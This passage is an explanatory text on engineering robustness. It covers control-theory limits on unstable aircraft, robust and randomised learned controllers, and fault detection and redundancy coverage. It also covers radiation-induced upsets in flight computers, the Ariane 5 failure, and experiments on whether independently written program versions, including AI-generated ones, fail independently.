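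*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares control design to digging a ditch. The designer can move the dirt but can't get rid of it.

The result assumes that the response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in every physical system. The idealised vehicle is an exception only because its motor and sensor respond instantly. With a delay of 0.1 s, the vehicle is still stable at gains of k = 2 and k = 10, but feedback now amplifies some gusts, by up to about 1.2 times at k = 2 and 3.1 times at k = 10.

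All the improvement and nearly all the deterioration have to fit below a frequency that Stein calls the available bandwidth. Beyond it, the designer can count only on the response becoming weak. In principle, a designer could spread the deterioration too thinly to notice over an infinite range of frequencies, but Stein points out that this would require the hardware to follow the model precisely at very high frequencies, which no hardware does.

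Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic control. It had an unstable pole at 6 per second and needed good performance up to a frequency of 3. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40. If the deterioration is spread evenly below that frequency, the peak of S is

exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.7

This peak guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several design teams had spent years trying to meet it and arguing about what the others were doing wrong. The aeroplane flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

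Grauer (2025), a NASA engineer, has since checked this calculation against detailed aircraft models in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. The paper confirmed the integral. In one model with an unstable pole at 3.0517, it came to 9.5872, which is exactly π times that number. Grauer also agreed that 40 was a suitable value for the available bandwidth, but explained it differently. Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware, mainly the flexing of the fuselage and the speed of the computers. Grauer traced it to the actuators together with the control law, which had raised it from about 25 to about 40. The integral therefore holds strictly, but the available bandwidth that engineers put into it depends partly on the design they are trying to judge.

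The same approach worked less well for the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to produce a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure also starts to flex at about half the frequency, so it isn't much easier to control. When Grauer estimated the available bandwidth from the hardware, Stein's formula predicted better robustness than the detailed models showed. Margins calculated directly from those models were acceptable. Grauer concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a design.

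These calculations also assume small movements, so a controller that is robust to small errors around one operating point may have no margin further away. Control surfaces have a maximum speed, and large commands can exceed it, which reduces the available bandwidth just when the aircraft needs it. A prototype of Saab's unstable JAS-39 fighter crashed on landing in 1989, and Stein cites media reports that attributed the crash to how its control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

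### Learned controllers

Engineers increasingly train controllers on data or in simulation, where there may be no simple equation to which W can be applied. The closest equivalent is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and its return is the total reward from following it, usually with less weight on later rewards.

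In the robust version, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, the designer knows only that the true probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. A policy's robust return is its lowest expected return over that set, and the best robust policy is the one with the highest robust return.

Suppose the vehicle can run at a high or a low gain for the next hour. In past records, it stayed within its limit in 99% of hours at the high gain and 97% at the low gain. But the records are short, and the true figures could plausibly be as low as 90% for the high gain and 95% for the low gain. The ordinary method compares the recorded figures and picks the high gain, while the robust method compares the lowest plausible figures and picks the low gain. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the robust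 approach as risk neutral but ambiguity averse. The decision maker values gambles with known odds at their average and guards only against not knowing the odds.

Finding the best robust policy is computationally hard for general uncertainty sets, so researchers usually assume that the set is "rectangular". In the most common version, the worst case can differ for every combination of state and action. This makes the problem tractable, but the set then includes systems that could not exist. If the vehicle's motor is 20% weaker than its designers thought, it is weaker everywhere on the line. A rectangular set also contains vehicles whose motor is weak on one side of the mark and strong on the other, and the policy gives up some performance to guard against them. A bound W that covers more than the actual delay also reduces performance.

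Another common approach is to randomise the simulation. Before each training run, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay from ranges the engineers have chosen. In its basic form, this training maximises the average result over the draws, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst one. If the program draws the vehicle's delay evenly between 0 and 0.2 s, a gain of 10 makes the vehicle unstable in about 21% of runs. Training rejects that gain only if the score penalises those runs heavily enough. If the range is 0 to 0.15 s, the same gain is stable in every run, and testing within that range would not reveal that a delay of 0.16 s makes it unstable.

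Schmidt, Plambeck and Fey, in *Assessing Robustness in Data-Driven Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose testing learned models without knowledge of their internal structure, by adding random changes to the test inputs and measuring how much the outputs change. In a temperature control system, the test found weak regions near the boundaries where a decision tree switches from one output to another. They warn that such tests give no formal guarantee and may cover only a small part of the possible changes. A model that passes can still be wrong about the real system, since the test compares the model's outputs only with each other.

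### Sets chosen in advance and open environments

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the machine operates. Engineers designed Ingenuity by hand rather than training it on data, but it faced an equivalent shift when it flew from pebbly ground to smooth sand.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily protect a system against changes in its environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets the uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given a historical dataset, such as those within a distance ε of the observed averages. More data lets engineers justify a smaller ε, which shrinks the set around the environment where they collected the data. If the environment then changes, the true probabilities are more likely to lie outside the set. The set protects against errors from having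 too little data about the original environment.

Schmidt and colleagues describe robustness in general as stable performance even under conditions that nobody anticipated during design. They also think real conditions will inevitably violate some design assumptions. But their formal definition starts with a perturbation function that somebody has to choose, so no test built on it can fully establish robustness in the general sense.

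Designers can make the set larger, but this requires a lower gain, which lets wind push the vehicle further off position. Covering every delay up to 1 s requires a gain below 1.57. Keeping the offset below 1 m in a wind of 0.1 m/s requires a gain above 0.1, and at a gain of 0.1 the vehicle is stable only for delays of less than 15.7 s. If the delay could be longer, no gain meets both requirements. A controller that updates its model while it runs could use a smaller set at any given moment, but it would depend on assumptions about how quickly the machine and its surroundings change.

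How the designers describe the set also matters, because a list of causes, such as ranges for mass and friction, covers only the causes that somebody thought of. A set defined by a bound on the size of the error can also cover unforeseen causes, provided their effects are small enough. If |W T| stays below 1, it makes no difference whether the error comes from ice on the motor, a slow cable or something no engineer has considered.

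But some changes are too large for any useful bound. If the vehicle's motor loses half its strength, the relative error is 50%. With no delay, the vehicle remains stable, but its offset in a steady wind doubles. If the motor stops, the error is 100% at every frequency. T is close to 1 at low frequencies for any controller that resists a steady wind. In this vehicle, T equals 1 at zero frequency, so the stability condition fails whatever the gain. The vehicle would need a second motor or some other way to move.

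## Recovery from hardware component failure

A second motor would let the vehicle recover from the failure of its first, but only if the computer detects the failure and switches to the spare. To be robust in this sense, a system must have at least a specified probability of recovering from each failure on a given list. Recovering means restoring a specified level of service within a set time, using only the outside help specified.

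Suppose the vehicle on its line has two position sensors. A complete claim might be that if the sensor it steers by sticks at zero, the vehicle returns to within 0.1 m of its mark in 5 seconds, without outside help, in at least 99% of cases. Changing any of these terms can change whether a system meets the claim. For example, Ingenuity recovered from its failed inclinometer with a software patch from Earth, so its recovery counts only if the claim allows outside help.

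Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2021) ask for much the same details in *Robustness*, a guide for software architects. They write each robustness requirement as a scenario that names an event such as a hardware failure, its source, the part of the system it affects, the conditions at the time, the required response and a way to measure that response. Typical measures are the time to detect the failure, the time to switch to a backup and the share of switches that succeed.

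The fault model, or list of failures considered, has to specify their kind, number and duration. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes permanent faults, such as a broken connector, from transient ones, such as a value corrupted once by a burst of radiation. Intermittent faults come and go, and engineers often can't reproduce them. How a component behaves when it fails also affects how easily other parts can detect the failure. A "fail-silent" component suppresses its wrong outputs, so other parts can detect the failure from the missing output. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong values is harder to detect.

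### The ten seconds after a sensor sticks

Suppose the vehicle is exactly on its mark when its only position sensor sticks at zero. With no feedback, the command stays at zero, and a high gain no longer helps against the wind. As with a failed computer, a wind of 0.1 m/s carries the vehicle to its 1 m limit in 10 seconds.

The sensor could also stick at its last reading. If that reading is 0.05 m, the steady offset for a gain of 2 per second in this wind, the command still cancels the wind exactly and the vehicle stays where it is. Nobody would notice the fault until the wind changed. If the wind dropped, the same command would push the vehicle to the limit on the other side in 10.5 seconds.

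### From detection to reconfiguration

Recovery usually takes four steps:

1. Detection establishes that something is wrong.
2. Diagnosis works out which component has failed and how badly.
3. Isolation cuts the failed component off, so that its outputs can do no more harm.
4. Reconfiguration gives its job to a spare, or changes the controller to manage without it.

In this section, "isolation" means cutting the faulty component off from the rest of the system. Control engineers often use the word to mean locating the fault, as *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) does.

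Crestani and colleagues describe three common ways to detect faults in robots. A timing check raises an alarm when a component stops responding, and a reasonableness check raises one when a value falls outside its permitted range. A position sensor stuck at zero passes both checks, because its readings arrive on time and zero is a valid position. The third method compares the reading with another source of information, either a second sensor or a mathematical model of the machine. The difference between the measurement and the model's prediction is called a residual.

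With two sensors, A and B, the computer can detect the fault. Suppose it steers by A, which sticks at zero while the vehicle is on its mark. After 2 seconds, A still reads zero and B reads 0.2 m. At least one must be wrong, but the computer can't identify which from the readings alone. The vehicle may have moved off its mark while A was stuck, or it may still be on its mark and B's reading has drifted.

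The model can't show which sensor has failed either while the vehicle is commanded not to move. A's readings fit still air and B's fit a wind of 0.1 m/s, and both are possible. The computer can find out by moving the vehicle. If it commands 0.6 m/s towards the upwind side for half a second, the position must change by 0.25 to 0.35 m, provided the wind stays within its limit of 0.1 m/s in either direction. A sensor whose reading doesn't change by about that much has failed. The test is safe whichever sensor has failed, since it leaves the vehicle within 0.35 m of its mark.

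The same test distinguishes a failed sensor from a failed motor:

| What has failed | Does A's reading change as predicted? | Does B's reading change as predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | no | yes |
| Sensor B | yes | no |
| Motor | no | no |

Crestani and colleagues call this reasoning "signature analysis" because each fault leaves its own pattern of residuals. They built it into the control software of a Pioneer-P3DX, a small wheeled robot, for an office delivery mission. The table works only if at most one component has failed, because two sensors stuck at the same time would produce the same pattern as a dead motor.

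In this example A has failed, so the computer ignores it and steers by B. The whole sequence takes 2.5 seconds, and the offset never exceeds 0.2 m. An alarm threshold below 0.2 m would save time, but ordinary sensor noise would cause more false alarms.

If the unused sensor B sticks while the vehicle is holding still, its reading stays close to A's and triggers no alarm. The fault then goes undetected until A also fails and the computer needs B. Repeating the test movement periodically can reveal the fault sooner, but the vehicle must briefly leave its position each time.

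Recovery without diagnosis is sometimes possible. If the computer steers by the average of the two readings, a sensor stuck at zero halves the effective gain and raises the steady offset from 0.05 to 0.1 m, which is well within the limit. But if the sensor sticks at 3 m, the vehicle settles 2.9 m upwind of its mark. Crestani and colleagues call methods that need no diagnosis passive and say they can deal with only a few faults. Active methods cover more faults but depend on a correct and timely diagnosis.

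The methods from control engineering mostly address faults in sensors and actuators. Crestani and colleagues doubt that these methods can handle the variety of faults, sometimes several at once, that a robot meets on a complex mission. In their survey, a robot that couldn't recover by itself usually shut down in a safe state, which ended its mission.

### Masking by majority vote

With three sensors, the computer can steer by the middle reading. If A sticks at zero while B and C both read 0.05 m, the middle value is 0.05 m and the vehicle stays where it is. The redundancy masks the failure without an interruption or the need for a diagnosis. Engineers apply the same idea to whole computers. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains triple modular redundancy, in which three channels do the same calculation and a voter picks the output, so two correct channels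 outvote a wrong one.

Masking suits systems that can't tolerate even a short interruption, but it requires a third unit that runs all the time, and the voter can itself fail. It also hides the loss of protection. Once A has stuck at zero, the vehicle performs as well as before, but if B also sticks at zero, the two will outvote C. A system that masks failures therefore still needs to detect and report them, unless its mission is so short that a second failure is very unlikely.

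### Coverage

Coverage, written c, is the probability that the system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. To see how much depends on it, take a system with two identical units, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails at a constant rate a, the units fail independently, and nobody repairs them. The system is still working at time t in two cases:

- Both units have survived. The probability of this is exp(−2at).
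- Exactly one unit has failed and the system recovered from the failure. The probability that exactly one has failed is 2[exp(−at) − exp(−2at)], and the system recovered with probability c.

Adding the two gives the system's reliability, the probability that it has worked throughout:

R(t) = exp(−2at) + 2c[exp(−at) − exp(−2at)]

Suppose each unit fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the mission lasts 100 hours, so that at = 0.01.

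| Arrangement | Probability of failure during the mission | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 1/a |
| Two units, c = 1 | 0.0001 | 1.5/a |
| Two units, c = 0.99 | 0.0003 | 1.49/a |
| Two units, c = 0.9 | 0.002 | 1.4/a |
| Two units, c = 0.5 | 0.01 | 1/a |
| Three units with a perfect majority voter | 0.0003 | 0.83/a |

The second unit makes failure a hundred times less likely with perfect coverage, but only about five times less likely if one recovery in ten fails. For short missions, the probability of failure is roughly 2(1 − c)at + (at)². The first term is the chance that one unit fails and the system doesn't recover, and the second is the chance that both units fail. At c = 0.9, the first term is 20 times larger than the second, so a designer would gain far more from better detection and switching than from more durable units.

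The pair's mean life is 1/(2a) + c/a, which exceeds a single unit's mean life of 1/a only if c is more than one half. The same condition determines whether the pair is more reliable at any given time, since its reliability minus that of a single unit is (2c − 1)[exp(−at) − exp(−2at)]. If c is below one half, adding the second unit makes the system less reliable, because first failures occur at twice the rate and the system survives fewer than half of them. If the vehicle's computer picked a sensor at random whenever the two disagreed, its coverage would be one half, and the second sensor would not improve reliability.

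A system of three units with majority voting has about the same probability of failure on this mission as a pair with 99% coverage. But its mean life is shorter than a single unit's because two of its three units must survive. It is more reliable than a single unit only while the failure rate multiplied by time, *at*, is below about 0.69.

High coverage is also hard to demonstrate. An engineer who deliberately causes 299 failures and sees 299 recoveries can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%. This holds only if the test failures are representative of those in service, which is hard to check for rare or unexpected failures.

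A system can fail to recover from a faulty unit even when its spare units are working. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar data centre SIDC, describes how this happened on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, on 7 October 2008. One of the three units that supplied air and motion data sent out false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to push the nose down, and more than 100 people were injured. Australian investigators attributed the accident to the faulty unit combined with a limitation in the design of the flight computers' software.

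### Common-cause failure

The formula assumes that the two units fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components, violates this assumption. Two sensors may share a power cable, ice up in the same weather or come from the same faulty batch, and identical copies of a program can fail together on the same input. On Ingenuity's last flight, one bad landing broke all four rotor blades.

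Even a rare shared cause of failure can cancel most of the benefit of a spare. Suppose the system's two units can fail separately, but a shared cause also disables both at once, at a tenth of the rate a. The probability of this shared failure during the mission is 0.001. With perfect coverage, separate failures contribute only 0.0001, so the total is 11 times what the formula predicts. Adding a third or fourth identical unit would hardly lower this total.

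Voting can make matters worse by rejecting the correct unit when two others are wrong in the same way. Designers therefore try to make redundant units fail differently. They can power the units separately, put them in different places or choose units that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a satellite receiver. Kazman and colleagues also recommend backing up a complex component with a simpler one, as manual steering backs up power steering in a car.

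### Robots that lose a leg or a rotor

Most robots have no spare leg or rotor, so if they lose one they have to use the remaining ones differently. In a well-known demonstration, *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully and colleagues first used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a large collection of gaits. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits and used each result to revise its estimates of how well the others would work. Even with a broken or missing leg, it found a gait that worked in less than two minutes, without having to diagnose the damage. That delay is acceptable for a walking robot that is in no danger while it experiments, but the vehicle on its line would drift 12 m in the same time.

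More recent controllers do most of this learning in advance and react while the robot is moving. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained one for Kyon, a four-legged robot that weighs 68 kg. Heavy robots have more trouble recovering than small ones because they can't step as quickly and their motors have less strength in reserve. In each simulated run, a motor lost some or all of its power at a random moment. Training used two neural networks. One evaluated the robot's actions and received the list of failed joints. The other controlled the robot and received only a short history of measurements such as joint angles and tilt, from which it learned to infer the missing information. The controller sends new targets to the joints 50 times a second and can change the stepping rate.

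Gravina and colleagues tested the controller on the real robot on flat ground. The tests included a complete loss of power in a joint while the robot was walking. They tested uneven ground only in simulation, where the controller also received a map of the terrain around each foot. A real robot would have to build that map from its own sensors. In the experiments, software imitated the failure by scaling down the motor's torque. This reasonably imitates a motor without power, but not a jammed joint, which is a separate fault in the fault model.

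*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested a four-legged robot, in simulation and on hardware, under four conditions: no failure, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. With both hind legs failed, the robot has to drag its body, so anyone claiming recovery has to specify whether dragging counts as restored service. Service can also include more than walking. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that a failed leg motor on a robot with an arm affects the arm's reach and steadiness, which earlier methods for walking robots didn't address.

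Flying robots have much less time to recover. A quadrotor drone uses its four rotors to control its total lift, its tilt in two directions and its heading. With three rotors it can't control all of these, so most methods give up control of the heading and let the drone spin. The rotor opposite the failed one also has to run at low power to keep the drone balanced, which reduces the available lift.

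Many studies have skipped detection by telling the controller which rotor had failed. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that detection is crucial because, if it takes too long, the original controller keeps flying the damaged drone and can put it in a state from which it can't recover. They also note that experimenters often stop a motor by software command, usually while the drone hovers or flies slowly, and that real damage such as a broken propeller is harder to detect.

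Zhou and colleagues' drone weighs 1.15 kg and checks for failures 200 times a second, using motor speeds and its estimated motion. After a rotor fails, it switches to a controller for three rotors and plans routes it can still fly. Four plates on the landing gear slow the resulting spin so its laser scanner can keep mapping the surroundings. In real flights with a failed rotor, it navigated through cluttered rooms and an unfamiliar forest. Earlier drones had often relied on satellite positioning or cameras installed around the test area. Zhou and colleagues believe theirs was the first to fly through unknown, complex surroundings after such a failure.

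*Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that a drone will stay on its path after completely losing a rotor. In a simulation, a 3 kg drone lost a rotor after 20 seconds and kept following a horizontal circle. The three-rotor controller took over as soon as the rotor failed, so the simulation supports the claim about control after the switch. A real drone would first have to detect the failure, as Zhou and colleagues' drone does.

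### Corrupted data in a flight computer

A dead rotor soon affects a drone's motion, but a computer can store a wrong number while all its parts still work. A high-energy particle striking a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which engineers call a single-event upset.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it occurs. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues flipped single bits in the software of a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Errors in mapping the surroundings did less harm than errors in planning or control. A map contains overlapping information, so correct data can make up for an error, but a control program may depend on a single number.

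Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, though not those inside the processor. According to Daniels, who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, the program took the further precaution of storing three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the others. The inverted copy also helps detect faults that affect all three copies at once. If a fault set them all to zero, they would no longer match, because the inverse of zero isn't zero.

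On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. The nose dropped for 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. A summary of the US investigation on the website NTSB Reports (2025) lists 22 people with minor injuries. The aircraft recovered within seconds and without help from the pilots if the required service was to keep flying under control, but it failed if that service included not injuring anyone on board.

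Attention turned to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an update, Airbus (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the modification by 1 December. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft and estimated that about 550 might need the modification, at three hours of work each.

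EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which the European aviation regulator issued in July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the ELAC only a "possible contributing factor" in the incident. It warns that in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. SIDC reports that Airbus used a simulator with real aircraft components to rule out every explanation except a single-event upset. Because no solar particle storm was in progress that day, SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause than radiation from the Sun.

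If a particle did flip a bit, it's still unclear why the aircraft's redundancy didn't mask the error. According to BEA's preliminary data, the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when control passes from one computer to another. If so, reconfiguration, which is meant to restore service, may have contributed to the pitch-down. Daniels guesses that the latest ELAC software contained a new function that the other channels didn't cross-check, and that the software didn't keep three copies of the critical data.

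FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the suspect software as an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight. The remedy was to revert to the previous version. Daniels infers from the episode that upsets are fairly common and that most aircraft systems handle them without anyone noticing. If so, the A320's coverage of this hardware fault depended on which version of the software it was running.

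## Recovery from software component failure

The definition of recovery from hardware failure also fits programs that crash, hang or produce wrong outputs, but the faults have a different cause. Motors wear out and wires crack, and two identical parts rarely fail at the same moment. Software faults are mistakes made in designing or writing the program, so every copy has them from the start, and an identical backup that receives the same input fails in the same way. A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out that the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't automatically carry over to software.

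### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The rocket measured its orientation and motion with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how the rocket lost both:

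1. A routine in each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into an integer. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the number was too large.
2. The programmers had not protected this conversion, so it raised an exception, which is a signal that a program can't carry out an instruction.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception.
4. The standby unit stopped, and the active one stopped almost immediately afterwards. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.

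Restarting a unit was not an option, because it can't easily work out the rocket's orientation again in flight.

The routine had no use after lift-off. It aligned the units before launch, and on earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for a while so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but engineers kept the routine because the software had worked well on Ariane 4. They had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units on it.

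The designers had considered only random hardware failures, for which shutting down a faulty unit and switching to a spare makes sense. Here, that response switched off two units whose hardware was working. More identical units would have stopped too, so the system's coverage for this fault was zero. *GURU* (2026) reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern in the digital control systems of nuclear plants.

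### Faults that vanish on retry

Suppose the vehicle on its line has a similar fault. Its program stores the offset as a whole number of millimetres between −128 and 127, and stops if the offset is outside that range. With a gain of 2 per second and a wind of 0.1 m/s, the offset settles at 50 mm and the program keeps running. In a wind of 0.3 m/s, the controller could hold the vehicle 150 mm from its mark, well within the 1 m limit, but the program stops after about a second, when the offset reaches 128 mm. A spare computer with the same program and sensor stops as well.

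If the program restarts within half a second, the wind will already have carried the vehicle about 0.28 m from its mark, so the program stops again at its first reading. Every later restart also fails, even if the wind drops, because the vehicle can't move back towards the mark without a working program.

Suppose instead that the program hangs if a radio message and a position reading arrive at exactly the same moment. A timer detects the missing commands and restarts the program, which takes 2 seconds. In a wind of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle drifts 0.2 m and then returns. The coincidence is unlikely to happen again soon.

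Engineers call a fault that recurs reliably a Bohrbug and one that seems to behave chaotically a Mandelbug. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) uses these categories to sort the faults found in the on-board software of 18 missions of NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Bohrbugs are easy to isolate and remove during testing. Mandelbugs are harder to find, but engineers may not need to correct them, since retrying the operation may work. Some Mandelbugs are "aging-related", meaning they can make failures more frequent the longer the program runs. A typical example is a fault that keeps a program from releasing memory it has used. A vehicle's operators could prevent the resulting failure by restarting the program in calm weather, before it runs out of memory.

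Alonso, Grottke and colleagues followed this up by studying eight missions in *The Nature of the Times to Flight Software Failure during Space Missions* (2012). To guide the choice of recovery methods, they tested separately for Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs whether failures became rarer or more frequent over time. The mix of bug types limits what restarting can achieve. If half of all failures recur on every retry, restarting can't give coverage above 50%. To calculate this limit, engineers need each type's share of failures in operation, which may be quite different from its share of faults in a database, since a single Bohrbug can cause many failures.

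Whether a retry works also depends on whether the trigger persists. If a single false reading of 3 m stops the vehicle's program, a restart succeeds once the sensor reads correctly again, even though the fault in the program is a Bohrbug.

### Methods of recovery

Restarting throws away everything the program has worked out, which made it useless on Ariane 5. Other methods keep more of the program's state or use different code:

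- In rollback, the program saves its state at regular intervals. When the system detects an error, it restores the last saved state and continues from there.
- In a recovery block, the system saves its state, runs a primary program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails the test, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternative program.
- In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification. All of them run on the same inputs, and a voter picks the majority output.
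- In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, verified controller takes over.

| Method | Faults it can handle | Faults it can't handle |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | crashes and hangs whose trigger has gone | faults whose trigger persists, undetected wrong outputs |
| Rollback | the same, with less lost work | the same, and errors already in the saved state |
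| Recovery block | also Bohrbugs, if the alternative program doesn't share them | wrong outputs that pass the acceptance test |
| N-version programming | crashes and wrong outputs in a minority of versions | the same failure in most versions, mistakes in the specification |
| Simplex | any misbehaviour of the complex controller that the monitor detects in time | wrong sensor data, faults in the monitor or the simple controller |

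Rollback restores the state of the program but not of the world. If the vehicle has drifted 0.2 m since the last save, the restored program starts with an offset that is wrong by 0.2 m, so it has to read the sensor again.

Recovery blocks depend on the acceptance test to detect failures. Suppose the test rejects only commands above 0.5 m/s, and a programming mistake gives every command the wrong sign, which pushes the vehicle away from its mark. At an offset of 0.05 m, the command is only 0.1 m/s, so it passes. In a wind of 0.1 m/s, the offset grows to 0.25 m in about half a second, and the command reaches the test's limit. The alternative program then takes over with ample room left. A test that also checked the sign would have caught the mistake immediately, but the designer would have had to think of including that check.

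A system running two versions of a program can detect when they disagree but, as with two sensors, can't use voting to decide which is right. Detection may be enough if the system has a safe state. Two early examples were a Swedish railway system, which turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed, and the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap control disconnected if a large difference persisted.

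### Do independently written programs fail independently?

If three versions fail independently, each on a fraction p of inputs, at least two of them fail together on about 3p² of inputs. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, a majority vote would fail on only about three in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that testing would not remove the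 same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 program versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 127 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

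About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked a possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

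Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote their objections and answer them:

- The critics called the programming process casual and thought that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates.
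- The critics considered the problem too small to allow much diversity, since the specification was six pages long. Their own latest experiment, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had used 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers less freedom to differ.
- In the UCLA experiment, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures are independent.

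The critics had no controlled comparison to show that a better process reduces shared failures, though they could still have been right. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 versions from four universities. The group used a development method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

Voting can still reduce failures. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a group of three with a vote failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million, by a rough calculation from the published counts. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability estimates based on independence may be far too optimistic, and that their result might not extend to other programs.

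AI has since made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five product lines. The agents used 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
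| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions with a vote | about 40 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs but only about three for the agents'. In the new experiment, one very bad version accounts for more than half of the average failures per version, but a vote easily masks it. Most of the remaining failures come from a mistake that many agents shared. They computed the circle through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle containing them. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average and 419 at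 most, so voting helped very little when two versions in a group shared the mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, with 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and it fell below 30% when the programs came from a single model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

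### Diverse plans for robots

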